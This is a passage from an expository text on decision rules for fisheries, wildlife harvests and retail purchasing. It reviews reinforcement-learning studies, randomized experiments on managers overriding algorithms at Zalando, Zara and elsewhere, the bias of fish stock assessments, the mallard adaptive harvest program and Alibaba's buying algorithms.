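If accurate forecasts don't guarantee good quotas, one alternative is to search for good quotas directly. In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions in a simulated environment, receives a score, and gradually changes its rule to raise the score. The rule is usually a neural network that calculates harvests from stock sizes, and the program never produces an explicit growth curve.

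Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared such rules with the best constant escapement and the best fixed share, which biologists call constant mortality. They used four simulated fisheries, each managed for up to 200 years. The score was the total catch. If any species fell to about a tenth of its natural level or less, the run ended with a penalty.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species, close to a tipping point | Learned rule about equal to constant escapement; fixed share clearly worse |
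| Three species, one of them fished | All about equal |
| Three species, two of them fished | Learned rule best, then fixed share, then constant escapement |
| The same, with one species' growth rate slowly halving | Same order |

In the last two fisheries, a predator feeds on both fished species, and most failed runs ended because the predator nearly died out. Constant escapement responds only to the stock that the fleet catches. The learned rule also had something like an escapement target for each fished species, but it restricted fishing when the predator became scarce. Constant escapement, the best rule for a single species, did worst here, behind even the fixed share that it beats in the single-species case. A more cautious fixed share prevented most collapses but gave up a considerable part of the profit.

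A second study, *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025), used a more realistic fishery, and its results were less favorable to the neural networks. It simulated walleye, a popular sport fish, in the lakes of Alberta. The fish have 20 age classes, the survey is off by about 10 percent, and in one year out of 40 the number of young fish is 10 to 30 times the usual level. The researchers tried three objectives: the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a catch of trophy fish, which counts only fish above a certain age. The table shows average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. Scores are comparable only within a column.

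| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with optimized settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network that sees the stock | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network that sees the stock and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The precautionary rules take a fixed share when the stock is large, a smaller share as it declines, and nothing below a lower limit. For the first two objectives, a fixed share or a precautionary rule with good settings did as well as a neural network, or nearly as well. The network did clearly better only when the objective was trophy fish, by about 30 percent. After an exceptionally good year for young fish, it set the catch to zero until those fish were old enough to count toward the objective, then raised it to as much as three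 quarters of the vulnerable stock in a year.

Most of that gain came from the additional information. Without the average weight, a network could not distinguish many small fish from a few big ones, and it did no better than a fixed share. The scores also depend on how thoroughly the computer searched. The precautionary rule becomes a fixed share when both of its stock limits are zero, yet the optimized version scored 89 for trophy fish against the fixed share's 96, so the search must have missed better settings.

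### When the simulator is wrong

Neither study tested what happens when the simulator is wrong. The networks were trained and tested in the same simulated fishery. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly varied the parameters of their most complex fishery, by a typical amount of up to 20 percent, and the learned rules still outperformed constant escapement. But they retrained the network and readjusted the escapement target for every new set of parameters. The test therefore shows that the advantage did not depend on one particular set of parameters, but it does not show whether a rule trained in one fishery works in another.

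The researchers call this method model-free because the learning program does not use the simulator's equations, but it still depends on them. The walleye networks needed 6 million simulated years of practice, far more than a real fishery could provide. Someone must first fit a simulator to the few years of real data, and a network trained on a mistaken simulator could exploit the mistake just as a formula would. The network can also behave oddly in situations that were rare in training. In the one-species fishery, it correctly closed the fishery below a certain stock size, except at some very low stock sizes, where it fished heavily. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that this was left over from early training, when stocks often collapsed and there was little to lose by catching the last fish.

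When a model has the right form, fitting it takes far less experience than learning without a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a test in a simulated cobweb market, where producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. In three versions of the market, the total shortfall from the best policy was between 12 and 43 for a program that fitted a model as it went along, and between 842 and 991 for Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't use a model.

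### Several models and many simulated worlds

Boettiger first proposes using a broader set of models. His own simulation shows that the models' variety matters more than their number, because all 42 of its logistic curves peaked at half of their unfished stock size. He notes that a flexible statistical curve, which can take almost any shape, would avoid the trap in this simple fishery if it were fitted to enough data from enough different stock sizes. Real ecosystems have so many interacting parts that no set of models is certain to include the true one.

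A manager can also test a policy that none of the models would lead them to choose. In the one-species fishery, suppose that overfishing has reduced the stock to 5.5 units and that the manager has halved model 2's growth rate to fit the poor catches. This model predicts that the stock will reach 6.7 units after two years without fishing, but it reaches about 7.5. The manager gives up two catches of about 0.6 units each and learns that a larger stock grows faster than any of these curves allow. The steady catch could then almost triple. But the manager cannot know this beforehand, and in most fisheries might learn nothing so valuable from a closure. Boettiger cautions that such experiments are not always a good idea.

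If no experiment can show which model is right, the manager can look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. The table shows the steady catch in Boettiger's fishery without noise, as a share of the largest steady catch, for each curve that might be true.

| Escapement | If model 2 is true | If the fourth-power curve is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 38% |
| 6 | 96% | 63% |
| 7 | 84% | 88% |
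| 8 | 64% | 100% |

An escapement of 7 gives at least 84 percent under both curves, although it is not the best choice under either. A manager who relies only on the more probable curve risks losing more than half of the catch.

Fisheries scientists apply this idea in management strategy evaluation. They simulate several harvest rules in a range of possible fisheries, including errors in the survey, and compare the results. Hicks, Stewart and Wilson (2025), in *IPHC Harvest Strategy Policy and Management Strategy Evaluation*, presented such tests to the commission that manages Pacific halibut. The simulations can also include changing conditions. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared rules for three stocks whose reproduction changes over time. Rules that adapted kept more fish in the water in bad periods and allowed larger catches in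 good ones. Bessell-Browne (2025), in *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies*, describes further options, such as models of several species and projections under different climate scenarios.

Adapting to productivity also carries a risk. Poor growth may be due to environmental change or to overfishing, and a manager in Boettiger's trap would blame the environment. A rule that lowers the escapement target whenever growth looks poor could make the overfishing permanent.

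Simulation tests also evaluate only the rules that analysts include, so they can miss a good one. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues point out that analysts usually test only rules based on the total stock, partly because the law prescribes them. Such a test would have missed the pulse fishing that worked well for trophy walleye. Reinforcement learning could search for new rules across many simulators at once, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think it will probably have to do so before it can succeed in real fisheries. They left this for later work because it takes much more computing and someone has to decide which simulators the program practices on, and in what order. A rule could still pass every test and fail in a real fishery if all the simulators leave out the same important fact.

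## Field experiments on managers who override an algorithm

Managers sometimes know an important fact that a model leaves out. Several retailers have tested whether profits rise when managers may override an algorithm, meaning change its decisions. In the clearest design, the algorithm recommends an action, a manager proposes an override, and the company carries out the override in some randomly chosen cases and ignores it in the others. Because the cases are chosen at random, the difference in profit between the two groups estimates the causal effect of letting the manager intervene.

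These experiments compare an algorithm alone with an algorithm that a manager can override, so they don't measure how well the manager would do unaided. Suppose the algorithm earns $100 alone and $94 with overrides. The manager might earn $60 or $110 without the algorithm, and the experiment's results would be the same. If overrides instead raised the profit to $105, the manager might still do badly alone, because the algorithm would have made most of the decisions.

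### Car parts marked for removal

In 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha published an experiment at a car parts retailer with stores across the United States. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the setting. A single car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and customers do not wait for a part. The retailer's algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales history to forecast demand for each part in each store, and recommended removing parts that were not worth stocking. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

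For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in randomly chosen others. The experiment covered more than 30,000 parts. Profitability was 5.77 percent lower in the stores where the company followed the overrides. For parts new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or declining.

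Stores in this business have very little sales data on a typical part. A store sells roughly its whole inventory once a year, so it may sell only one unit of such a part. If sales occur independently at that rate, the store will sell none in 37 percent of years, and a buyer learns little from a year without a sale. An algorithm can combine the records of many stores, which helps with an established part but not with one that has hardly sold anywhere. Buyers can also learn about new parts from the original manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts ordered from these suppliers, who therefore learn early which parts are in demand. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers often exchange such information.

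Private information is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not vary what the buyers knew. The buyers also overrode the algorithm only to keep a part. Demand tends to grow for new parts and shrink for old ones, so a buyer who had no private information and kept every part might also have gained on new parts and lost on old ones.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports another large experiment, at a spare-parts chain. The chain's buyers could change the demand forecast, but not the decision an inventory algorithm then made from it. Profitability was on average 4.92 percent higher with the buyers' changes than in the comparison group, where the algorithm used its own forecast.

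The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. As in the first experiment, the decisions were about which stores should carry which parts. Before the experiment, the two groups of products had similar margins, inventories and suppliers, and about 3 percent of the products in each group were new. On average, a product was added to about 5 stores and removed from about 21.

The merchants improved some forecasts much more than others. The table shows the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of stores. "High earners" are the half of products that contributed the most profit the previous year.

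| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low earners | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |

The increase for low earners could be due to chance, but the improvements for high earners and new products were statistically significant. Profit followed a similar pattern, with the top tenth of products by earnings accounting for 66 percent of the net benefit and the top fifth for 97 percent. In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Kesavan and colleagues suggest that merchants do best when they have a reason to make an effort, the algorithm leaves room for improvement, and they have the ability to improve on it. The researchers used supplier size as a measure of ability and found that merchants added more profit on parts from large suppliers.

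For established parts, the merchants left the average forecast error unchanged but raised the profit from high earners. Their forecasts were somewhat better for parts that earned a lot and somewhat worse for parts that earned little. These changes cancelled out in the average error but not in the profit.

Kesavan and colleagues also derive a condition for when an adjustment reduces the noise in a forecast. Let ε be the algorithm's error (forecast minus demand), with standard deviation s, and let η be the merchant's adjustment, with standard deviation m. The variance of the new error is

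s² + m² + 2·cov(ε, η)

The adjustments add their own variance, m², so they reduce the total only if they tend to offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough. This requires the correlation between ε and η to be below −m/(2s). If the adjustments are typically as large as the algorithm's errors, the correlation has to be below −0.5. If they are twice as large, no correlation is strong enough. A manager with real private information can therefore still make the forecast worse by reacting to it too strongly.

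The merchants met this condition. Their adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the algorithm's errors of −2,065, so they reduced the variance of the errors by about 1,770. The merchants seem to have known something about individual products. They were not simply correcting a steady bias in the algorithm, since their average adjustment was only 0.32 units. Their adjustments were also close to the right size, since making each one 13 percent smaller would have increased the reduction in variance by only 2 percent.

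### Why the two results differ

Human changes raised profits on new products in both experiments, but the results differed for established products. Overriding removal decisions lowered profits on mature and declining parts, while changing the forecast raised profits on high-earning established parts and had no significant effect on other established parts. A difference in the share of new products therefore cannot fully explain why the experiments' results differed.

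The more likely reason is what people were allowed to change. In the first experiment, buyers could only keep a part or let it go, and they mostly kept it. In the second, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, and their changes nearly balanced out. A merchant who expected to sell two more units also did not have to decide whether they justified the shelf space, because the algorithm did that. Flicker's laboratory experiments with private information support this division of labor. Schweitzer and Cachon had warned that managers might distort their forecasts to get the quantity they wanted, but these merchants' average adjustment was near zero, which gives little sign that they did so as a group.

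Asking workers for forecasts may also help persuade them to follow an algorithm's advice. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi reports a field experiment at a beverage vending-machine business. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but were more willing when the algorithm took their own forecasts into account.

The quality of the algorithms could also matter, since a poor forecast leaves more for a person to correct, but there is no common measure for comparing the two. The first experiment compared stores and the second compared products, and the merchants may have differed in skill. To isolate the cause, a company would have to randomly choose which merchants can change the forecast and which can change the decision, for the same kinds of products, and neither experiment did this.

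### Discounts at Zalando

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested overrides at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. Every week, an algorithm sets a discount between 0 and 70 percent for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialize in one type of clothing, can override it only with a lower price. They choose the same discount for all countries. Their overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices.

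Zalando can rank overrides in advance by comparing the profit margins it forecasts at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. To limit the risk, the company included only the lower-ranked half of the overrides in the first experiment, for about 32,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, it blocked the overrides in randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. The company blocked overrides of every rank in the chosen groups. The table shows what happened to products when the company blocked their overrides.

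| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (lower-ranked half only) | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Sales fell in every case because blocking a discount makes the product more expensive, by about a third in the first experiment and about 15 percent in the second. The 237 percent increase is so large mainly because it starts from a small base. The base is small because, without the blocking, losses on some of these products would have partly offset profits on others.

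The second experiment is more representative. Blocking every override had no significant effect on profit, either for the products concerned or for the whole range. But blocking the higher-ranked overrides reduced profit on those products by about a third. Zalando could therefore have used a forecast it already had to keep the good overrides and block many of the bad ones.

The algorithm did not choose these better prices itself partly because Zalando limits how far it can change a price in a week and how large a discount it can give. The company sets these limits because sales data are sparse and forecasts for unusual prices are unreliable. Managers can go beyond them. Huelden and colleagues believe that the best overrides were those where a manager's knowledge and the forecast both supported a price outside the limits. If so, managers improved prices partly because they were allowed to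 exceed the limits, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of their private information. The bad overrides probably did poorly largely because of the uniform discounts, which ignore differences in demand between countries. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more from country to country.

Both experiments counted only about two weeks of profit. A blocked discount leaves more clothes in the warehouse, and the company may have to sell them more cheaply later. The figures may therefore make blocking look somewhat better than it was.

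### Clearance prices at Zara

A trial at the fashion retailer Zara is closer to a test of unaided judgment. Until 2007, Zara's managers set clearance prices from experience and weekly sales reports. They mainly marked clothes down when the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, built a model that forecasts demand at each price and searches for the prices that maximize revenue over the whole sale. Clearance pricing is a repeated resource decision, although the stock does not regrow.

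In early 2009, the model suggested prices in Belgium for 12 groups of women's clothing, while managers priced the other eight groups as before. In Ireland, it was the other way round. Managers set all the prices in seven other countries, which served as a baseline for how the two sets of groups normally compared. Managers could reject the model's prices but usually accepted them, so the trial compared a model under human supervision with managers who had no model.

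Zara measures clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have brought in at regular prices, typically about 50 percent. The model raised this share by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland, which increased clearance revenue by a little over 5 percent. Caro and Gallien report 5.8 percent, but that figure excludes an Irish product group in which managers had often rejected the model's prices. The model produced these gains even though its weekly sales forecasts were off by about 24 percent on average.

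The trial was controlled but not randomized, and Zara chose the two countries. This matters because the same calculation gives a "gain" of 2.3 points in Ireland and a "loss" of 1.7 points in Belgium for 2007, when there was no model. Subtracting these reduces the model's estimated effect to 0.3 points in Ireland and raises it to 4.4 in Belgium. The average is still about 2.4 points, or nearly 5 percent of revenue, but two countries are too few to estimate it precisely.

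When Zara introduced the system more widely, managers followed it less than the company had expected. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the 2010 winter sales, managers of countries with Zara's own stores accepted 61 percent of its recommendations and franchise managers 46 percent. Half of the time, the system recommended no further markdown for the week, while the managers' median markdown was 20 percent. Managers were more likely to deviate when stock was selling slowly, which suggests they were still trying to clear their stock. A revenue-maximizing price can leave some clothes unsold. In Ireland, for instance, Zara sold about 80 percent of the stock in the groups priced with the model, compared with 90 percent of the same groups in Belgium, where managers set the prices.

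Zara then showed managers their revenue measure on the screen, which made no significant difference. A year later, Zara added the previous year's figure for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance rose by about 9 percentage points relative to other managers' acceptance. Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized test. The increase was largest among managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, but some of them would probably have moved toward the average anyway. The study also did not randomly block any overrides, so it does not show how much revenue overrides cost.

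### When stores reorder, and how much

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) is a field study of a system that recommends when store managers should reorder goods and how much they should order. It found that managers often postponed recommended orders and placed orders when the system recommended none. When they did order at the recommended time, they tended to increase the quantity. They complied least when the algorithm was most precise, a pattern the study calls a compliance trap.

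The condition for useful adjustments shows why this pattern is harmful. Suppose managers typically change a forecast by 12 units. If the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, the changes help as long as their correlation with those errors is below −0.3. If the standard deviation is only 5 units, changes of that size can't improve the forecast, whatever private information the managers have. Managers probably feel most confident when demand is steady, which is also when an algorithm can easily forecast it.

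Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced a recommendation system in some stores but not others. The system improved service levels by 2.9 percent without additional inventory and reduced the time managers spent on ordering by 36.5 percent. It used only a moving average of past sales, which reacts slowly. If sales jump from 10 to 20 units a day, a seven-day average is still about 11 after the first day. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, and said in interviews that they expected demand to rise before the system's recommendations did. They postponed orders for slow-selling items because they worried about overstocking.

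The chain varied which stores had the system, but it did not vary whether managers' overrides took effect. The experiment therefore shows that managers with recommendations did better than managers without them, but not which overrides were worth making.

### Managers' errors and algorithms' errors

In these businesses, the algorithms made most of their errors where data were scarce or out of date, as with new car parts, sudden increases in demand and unusual discounts. Managers' errors more often came from applying a habit or goal too widely, such as keeping parts, clearing stock or charging the same price everywhere. These errors tend to be in the same direction, so they do not cancel out over many decisions.

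Managers and fitted models make some of the same mistakes. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines why managers order less than the system proposes after an item has sold out, when one might expect them to order more. It attributes this to censorship bias, in which people estimate demand from sales and overlook the customers who found an empty shelf. The airline formula that treated ticket sales as demand had the same flaw.

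*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which covers 19,417 combinations of items and stores at a supermarket chain, notes that managers may also depart from a system's advice because their incentives differ from its goal of minimizing cost. In data from a large retailer, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that overrides improved forecasts when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from people with other interests.

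The override experiments mainly show what managers know and which mistakes they make when they can choose where to intervene. Zara's trial and the convenience-store experiment provide more direct evidence about unaided judgment, and both favor decisions made with a model's help. Zara's gain of about 5 percent is small compared with the students' losses in the herring game, perhaps because Zara's managers were experienced, or because a badly chosen clearance price still sells some clothes.

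## Records of fitted models in use in fisheries, wildlife and purchasing

Fisheries agencies, wildlife managers and online retailers have used fitted models for years, but they have rarely chosen at random which stocks or products to use them for. Their records therefore show what happened with a model and hardly ever what would have happened without it. Simply comparing these stocks or products with the rest can mislead, because agencies tend to assess stocks that earn a lot or have good data, and a retailer may automate the products that its buyers find tedious.

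Scientists choose a model's data and assumptions, and ministers or executives decide what to do with the results, so it is hard to assign blame for a failure. The records are better evidence of the size, direction and duration of errors in working models.

### The collapse of northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and southern Labrador once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Canada took control of most of these waters in 1977 and closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Between those years, government scientists advised on the yearly quota using a model that reconstructs a stock from the ages of the fish caught. Such a model is most reliable for past years because it counts fish only once they have been caught. To estimate the current stock, the scientists also used research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers.

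Canada aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Later reconstructions suggest that the fleet took at least twice that share for much of the 1980s because estimates of the current stock were far too high. These estimates raised the quotas, and optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the industry to build more capacity than the stock could support.

Commercial catch rates can stay high while a stock declines because crews go where the fish are. Suppose the catch per day is proportional to the square root of the stock, since the remaining fish gather in places the crews know. If the stock halves over ten years, the catch rate falls by 29 percent. If better equipment also raises catches by 3 percent a year, the catch rate ends only 5 percent below its starting level. An analyst who assumes that catch rates are proportional to the stock will conclude that the stock has barely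 changed.

It is less certain how much over-reliance on commercial catch rates contributed to the collapse of northern cod. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* notes that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of northern cod against the available data, and re-examines this one by testing other relationships between catch rates and stock size.

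The cause of the final decline was also in dispute. According to Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, assessment scientists concluded that more cod had died of natural causes. They did so partly because they assumed that the survey's errors for fish of different ages were independent. But a survey ship that misses a large school may undercount several ages at once. An analyst who treats those errors as independent will mistake one bad survey for several separate signs that the fish have died.

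*Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the decline of cod stocks to fishing. The remaining spawners could still produce many young, but fleets caught a larger share of the fish as the stocks shrank. This happens whenever a quota doesn't fall along with the stock. For example, a catch of 200,000 tons is 20 percent of a million-ton stock but 40 percent of a 500,000-ton stock.

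The collapse is strong evidence against trusting a single estimate but weak evidence for relying on unaided judgment. Fishers' experience conflicted in the 1980s, when inshore fishers complained of poor catches while offshore trawler crews still did well. When the scientists sharply lowered their estimates in 1989, the government cut the quota by less than the new assessment implied.

### Whether stock estimates lean toward overfishing

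Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) checked how common errors like those for northern cod are. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, they compared old and new assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. They took 756 estimates of the spawning stock, each for the last year that an older assessment covered, and looked up the newest assessment's estimate for the same year. The newest assessment should usually be more accurate because it uses later data on the same fish.

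The older assessments were too optimistic for 152 stocks and too pessimistic for 77. On average, they overstated stock size, as a share of its historical maximum, by 11.5 percent. About 17 percent of the estimates were more than one and a half times the later value, and 8.5 percent were more than double. Successive assessments typically differed by a factor of 1.4 for the same year. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, the factor was 1.49, far more than the individual models' reported uncertainty.

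Overestimation was worse for depleted stocks. For stocks that had fallen below a tenth of their maximum, estimates from 14 years before the newest assessment were about twice the revised values. For stocks near their maximum, they were about 19 percent too low. Edgar and colleagues also found "phantom recoveries", in which an assessment showed an overfished stock growing in the most recent years but later assessments did not show that growth. A phantom recovery gives managers false reason to allow more fishing, because the stock appears both larger than it is and growing.

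Part of the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks may come from how the researchers sorted them. Suppose every stock is really at 40 percent of its maximum, and every assessment is unbiased but equally likely to put it at 30 or 50 percent. The stocks that the newest assessment puts at 30 percent had earlier estimates averaging 40, so the old assessments seem a third too high. For stocks that the newest assessment puts at 50 percent, the old ones seem a fifth too low. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they identified overfished stocks by their size five years earlier, but this does not remove the problem if the same assessment supplies both figures. The overall average of 11.5 percent is more convincing because it covers all the stocks and so doesn't depend on how they are sorted.

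An average bias of this size would do little damage by itself. In the fishery from the first section, a manager who always overestimates the stock by 10 percent and follows the constant-escapement rule leaves about 1,710 tons in the water instead of 1,967, and the steady catch is only 2 percent below the best possible. Large errors can do much more damage. If the stock before fishing is 2,824 tons and the estimate is twice that, the rule sets a quota of 3,681 tons, which is more than the whole stock. Taking 30 percent of the estimate would remove 60 percent of the stock, which is also very harmful but leaves some fish to breed.

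Errors in real fisheries therefore seem to lean toward overfishing, as the fitted models' failures did in Holden and Ellner's herring game, and the rare large errors matter most. The stocks in the sample are better documented and managed than most, so the sample probably doesn't exaggerate the problem by including neglected fisheries.

### Why the estimates were too high

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study by Edgar and colleagues, Froese and Pauly (2024) mainly blame the models' assumptions about how well a depleted stock reproduces. A model that assumes a few spawners produce almost as many young as a large stock will predict a recovery whether or not one is under way. Froese and Pauly cite a test on nearly 100 stocks in which a simple two-parameter growth model matched the observed catches and stock sizes better than a widely used complex model.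 Froese was lead author on that test. Edgar and colleagues did not compare types of model.

After correcting for likely bias, Edgar and colleagues estimated that 53 of the 230 stocks, rather than 41, had fallen below a fifth of their maximum, an increase of 29 percent. The correction raised the number below a tenth from 13 to 24. Froese and Pauly overstate the first result when they write that 29 percent of the stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classifies as maximally sustainably fished are really overfished.

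Human judgment may also contribute to the bias. A complex assessment can have more than 40 parameters and settings, and the data do not determine all of them. Edgar and colleagues suspect that modelers sometimes choose values that give the results they expect, and they mention reports that openly describe adjusting parameters to avoid a predicted collapse. Managers may then pick the most optimistic of several scenarios. Bias was greater where the sea was warming and smaller where the data went back further. Recent assessments were no less biased than older ones.

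Correcting such errors late can be expensive. In The Conversation (2024), Edgar reported that the Australian federal government had set aside about A$24 million to buy back fishing permits. He thought the buyback would probably have been unnecessary if accurate models had shown the depletion a decade earlier.

Froese and Pauly recommend that agencies correct their estimates for past bias, and that managers use the low end of the estimated range when the results are in serious doubt. They also recommend that managers apply common sense when a depleted stock repeatedly appears to recover without growing. In effect, managers would override the estimates only to reduce fishing. This would have helped with northern cod, but it would also reduce the catch from stocks that really are recovering.

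### Four models of the mallard

The longest-running example of formal learning in wildlife management is adaptive harvest management, which the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used since 1995 to regulate duck hunting. The Service chooses between a few sets of rules on season length and the number of ducks a hunter may shoot per day, mainly a restrictive, a moderate and a liberal set. For mallards that breed in the middle of the continent, the objective is the largest total harvest over the long term.

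When the program began, biologists disagreed about whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or replace some of them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 ducks would die of natural causes in a year and that hunters shoot 10 beforehand. If hunting deaths are additive, 30 percent of the other 90 still die, and 63 survive. If they are compensatory, only 20 of the 90 die of natural causes, and 70 survive, as they would have without hunting. Biologists also disagreed about whether ducks reproduce much less or only slightly less when there are many of them. Combining the two views on each question gives four models.

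Each year, a computer found the best rules given the number of ducks, the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies and the current weights of the four models. Each model then predicted the next spring's population, and an aerial survey counted the birds. Models that had predicted the count well gained weight. If two models start at 50 percent each and the count is twice as probable under one of them, that model's weight rises to 67 percent.

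The table combines the weights of the models that share each assumption. The 2003 figures come from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003), and the 1995 and 2019 figures come from the agency's report for the 2022 season.

| Year | Reproduction falls only slightly | Hunting deaths are additive |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2003 | 91% | 58% |
| 2019 | over 99% | 72% |

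The program nearly resolved how crowding affects reproduction, but not whether hunting deaths are additive. Over 24 years, the odds that they are additive rose from even to about 2.6 to 1, an average increase of 4 percent a year. At that pace, it would take roughly another 90 years to reach a 99 percent probability. Progress was probably slow because the program kept choosing the same hunting rules, which provided a poor test of the effect of hunting. The test of crowding was much better because the number of mallards varied between 6.3 and 11.9 million.

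The four models also shared some errors. The weights changed little until all four underestimated population growth from 1998 to 1999. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service thought every model might be missing an important factor, which changing the weights could not have supplied. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) describes a correction for the opposite error, an 11 percent overestimate of population growth. The Service also revised how it updated the weights. It warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with its biology, as in Boettiger's forecast trap.

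### What the duck program has achieved

By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four weighted models for these mallards with a single model that combines counts with data from banded birds, according to its report for that year. The Service uses the new model to estimate how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly crowding affects reproduction, rather than to test whether hunting deaths are additive or compensatory. It still uses model weights for some other ducks, such as scaup.

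The change of method has made little difference to mallard hunters. The liberal season was the computed choice in all four regions for 2022, under the old models, and for 2024 and 2025, under the new one. Although the old weights had moved toward the most cautious of the four models, the liberal season, in which hunters shoot about 11 percent of adult males, remained the best choice.

In 2023, the survey found 2.22 million pintails, and the recommended limit for the following season was one bird a day. In 2024, it found only 1.97 million, but the recommended limit rose to three. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) attributes the rise to an interim strategy with a new population model, which had replaced the old strategy. Whether the new limit is better depends on which model is more accurate, and a few more counts will not be enough to tell.

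People also limit what the program may recommend. In 2003, at the request of regional councils, the Service ruled out closing the season when there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When it redefined the population in 2008 to exclude Alaska, it first considered a threshold of 5.25 million. Simulations showed that this threshold would make closures 70 percent more frequent in the two central regions, so the Service chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same.

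No comparable population shows what would have happened without the program. Mallards numbered 6.61 million in 2024, near the bottom of their range since 1992. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports a further low in this year's survey, although the total number of ducks was close to its long-term average. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group that many hunters support, reports that biologists consider prairie water far more important than current hunting levels, so poor management need not be the cause of the low mallard numbers. The group expects liberal seasons again in 2027–28.

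If hunting has only a small effect on mallard numbers, the program could not have rescued the mallard or done it much harm. Its clearest achievement is that managers state the objective and the options in advance and record a prediction that they can check against the next count. This has continued for three decades, although the pandemic stopped the main surveys in 2020 and 2021 and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to rely on the models' forecasts. A change in August 2026 simplified the legal process, but the Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) states that it will still decide on harvest levels every year.

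A lasting change in habitat could cause more trouble, because it may also change the best harvest. Runge and Ashander (2023) studied this with a simulated population resembling mallards, and noted that natural resource managers still rarely allow for changing conditions in their decisions.

### Alibaba's buyers and its algorithms

Retailers can learn faster than duck managers because they make many more decisions. Human buyers at the Chinese company Alibaba used to receive recommendations from an algorithm and could ignore them. In *AI vs. Human Buyers*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared this practice with a new system in which the algorithm's orders are final. The buyers therefore had computed advice, as did the managers in the randomized override experiments.

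*When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, describes the trial. It began in April 2020 at a supermarket in Shanghai and continued from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, an online store with more than 500 million monthly users. The company tried two algorithms that used reinforcement learning and drew on data such as page views and social media trends. The second also learned how suppliers respond to orders. It might estimate, for example, that an order of twice the normal size takes 30 percent longer to arrive and that the supplier delivers 20 percent less of it.

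Liu and colleagues found that the algorithms reduced both inventory and the share of products out of stock. This is better than reducing only one, since a company can avoid empty shelves simply by buying more. For goods with sales of $10 million a day, the estimated gain was $19 million a year with the first algorithm and $31 million with the second, or about 0.5 and 0.8 percent of sales.

The difference was most striking during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when human buyers placed larger orders and still ran out of stock more often. If a store has ten days of stock left and deliveries normally take ten days, a worried buyer might double the order, which by the figures above would take 13 days to arrive. The shelf would be empty for three days, and then 60 percent more goods would arrive than in a normal delivery. If demand had returned to normal by then, the store would have too much stock. When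 many retailers do this at once, they all wait longer. The mistake resembles the one players made in the beer game.

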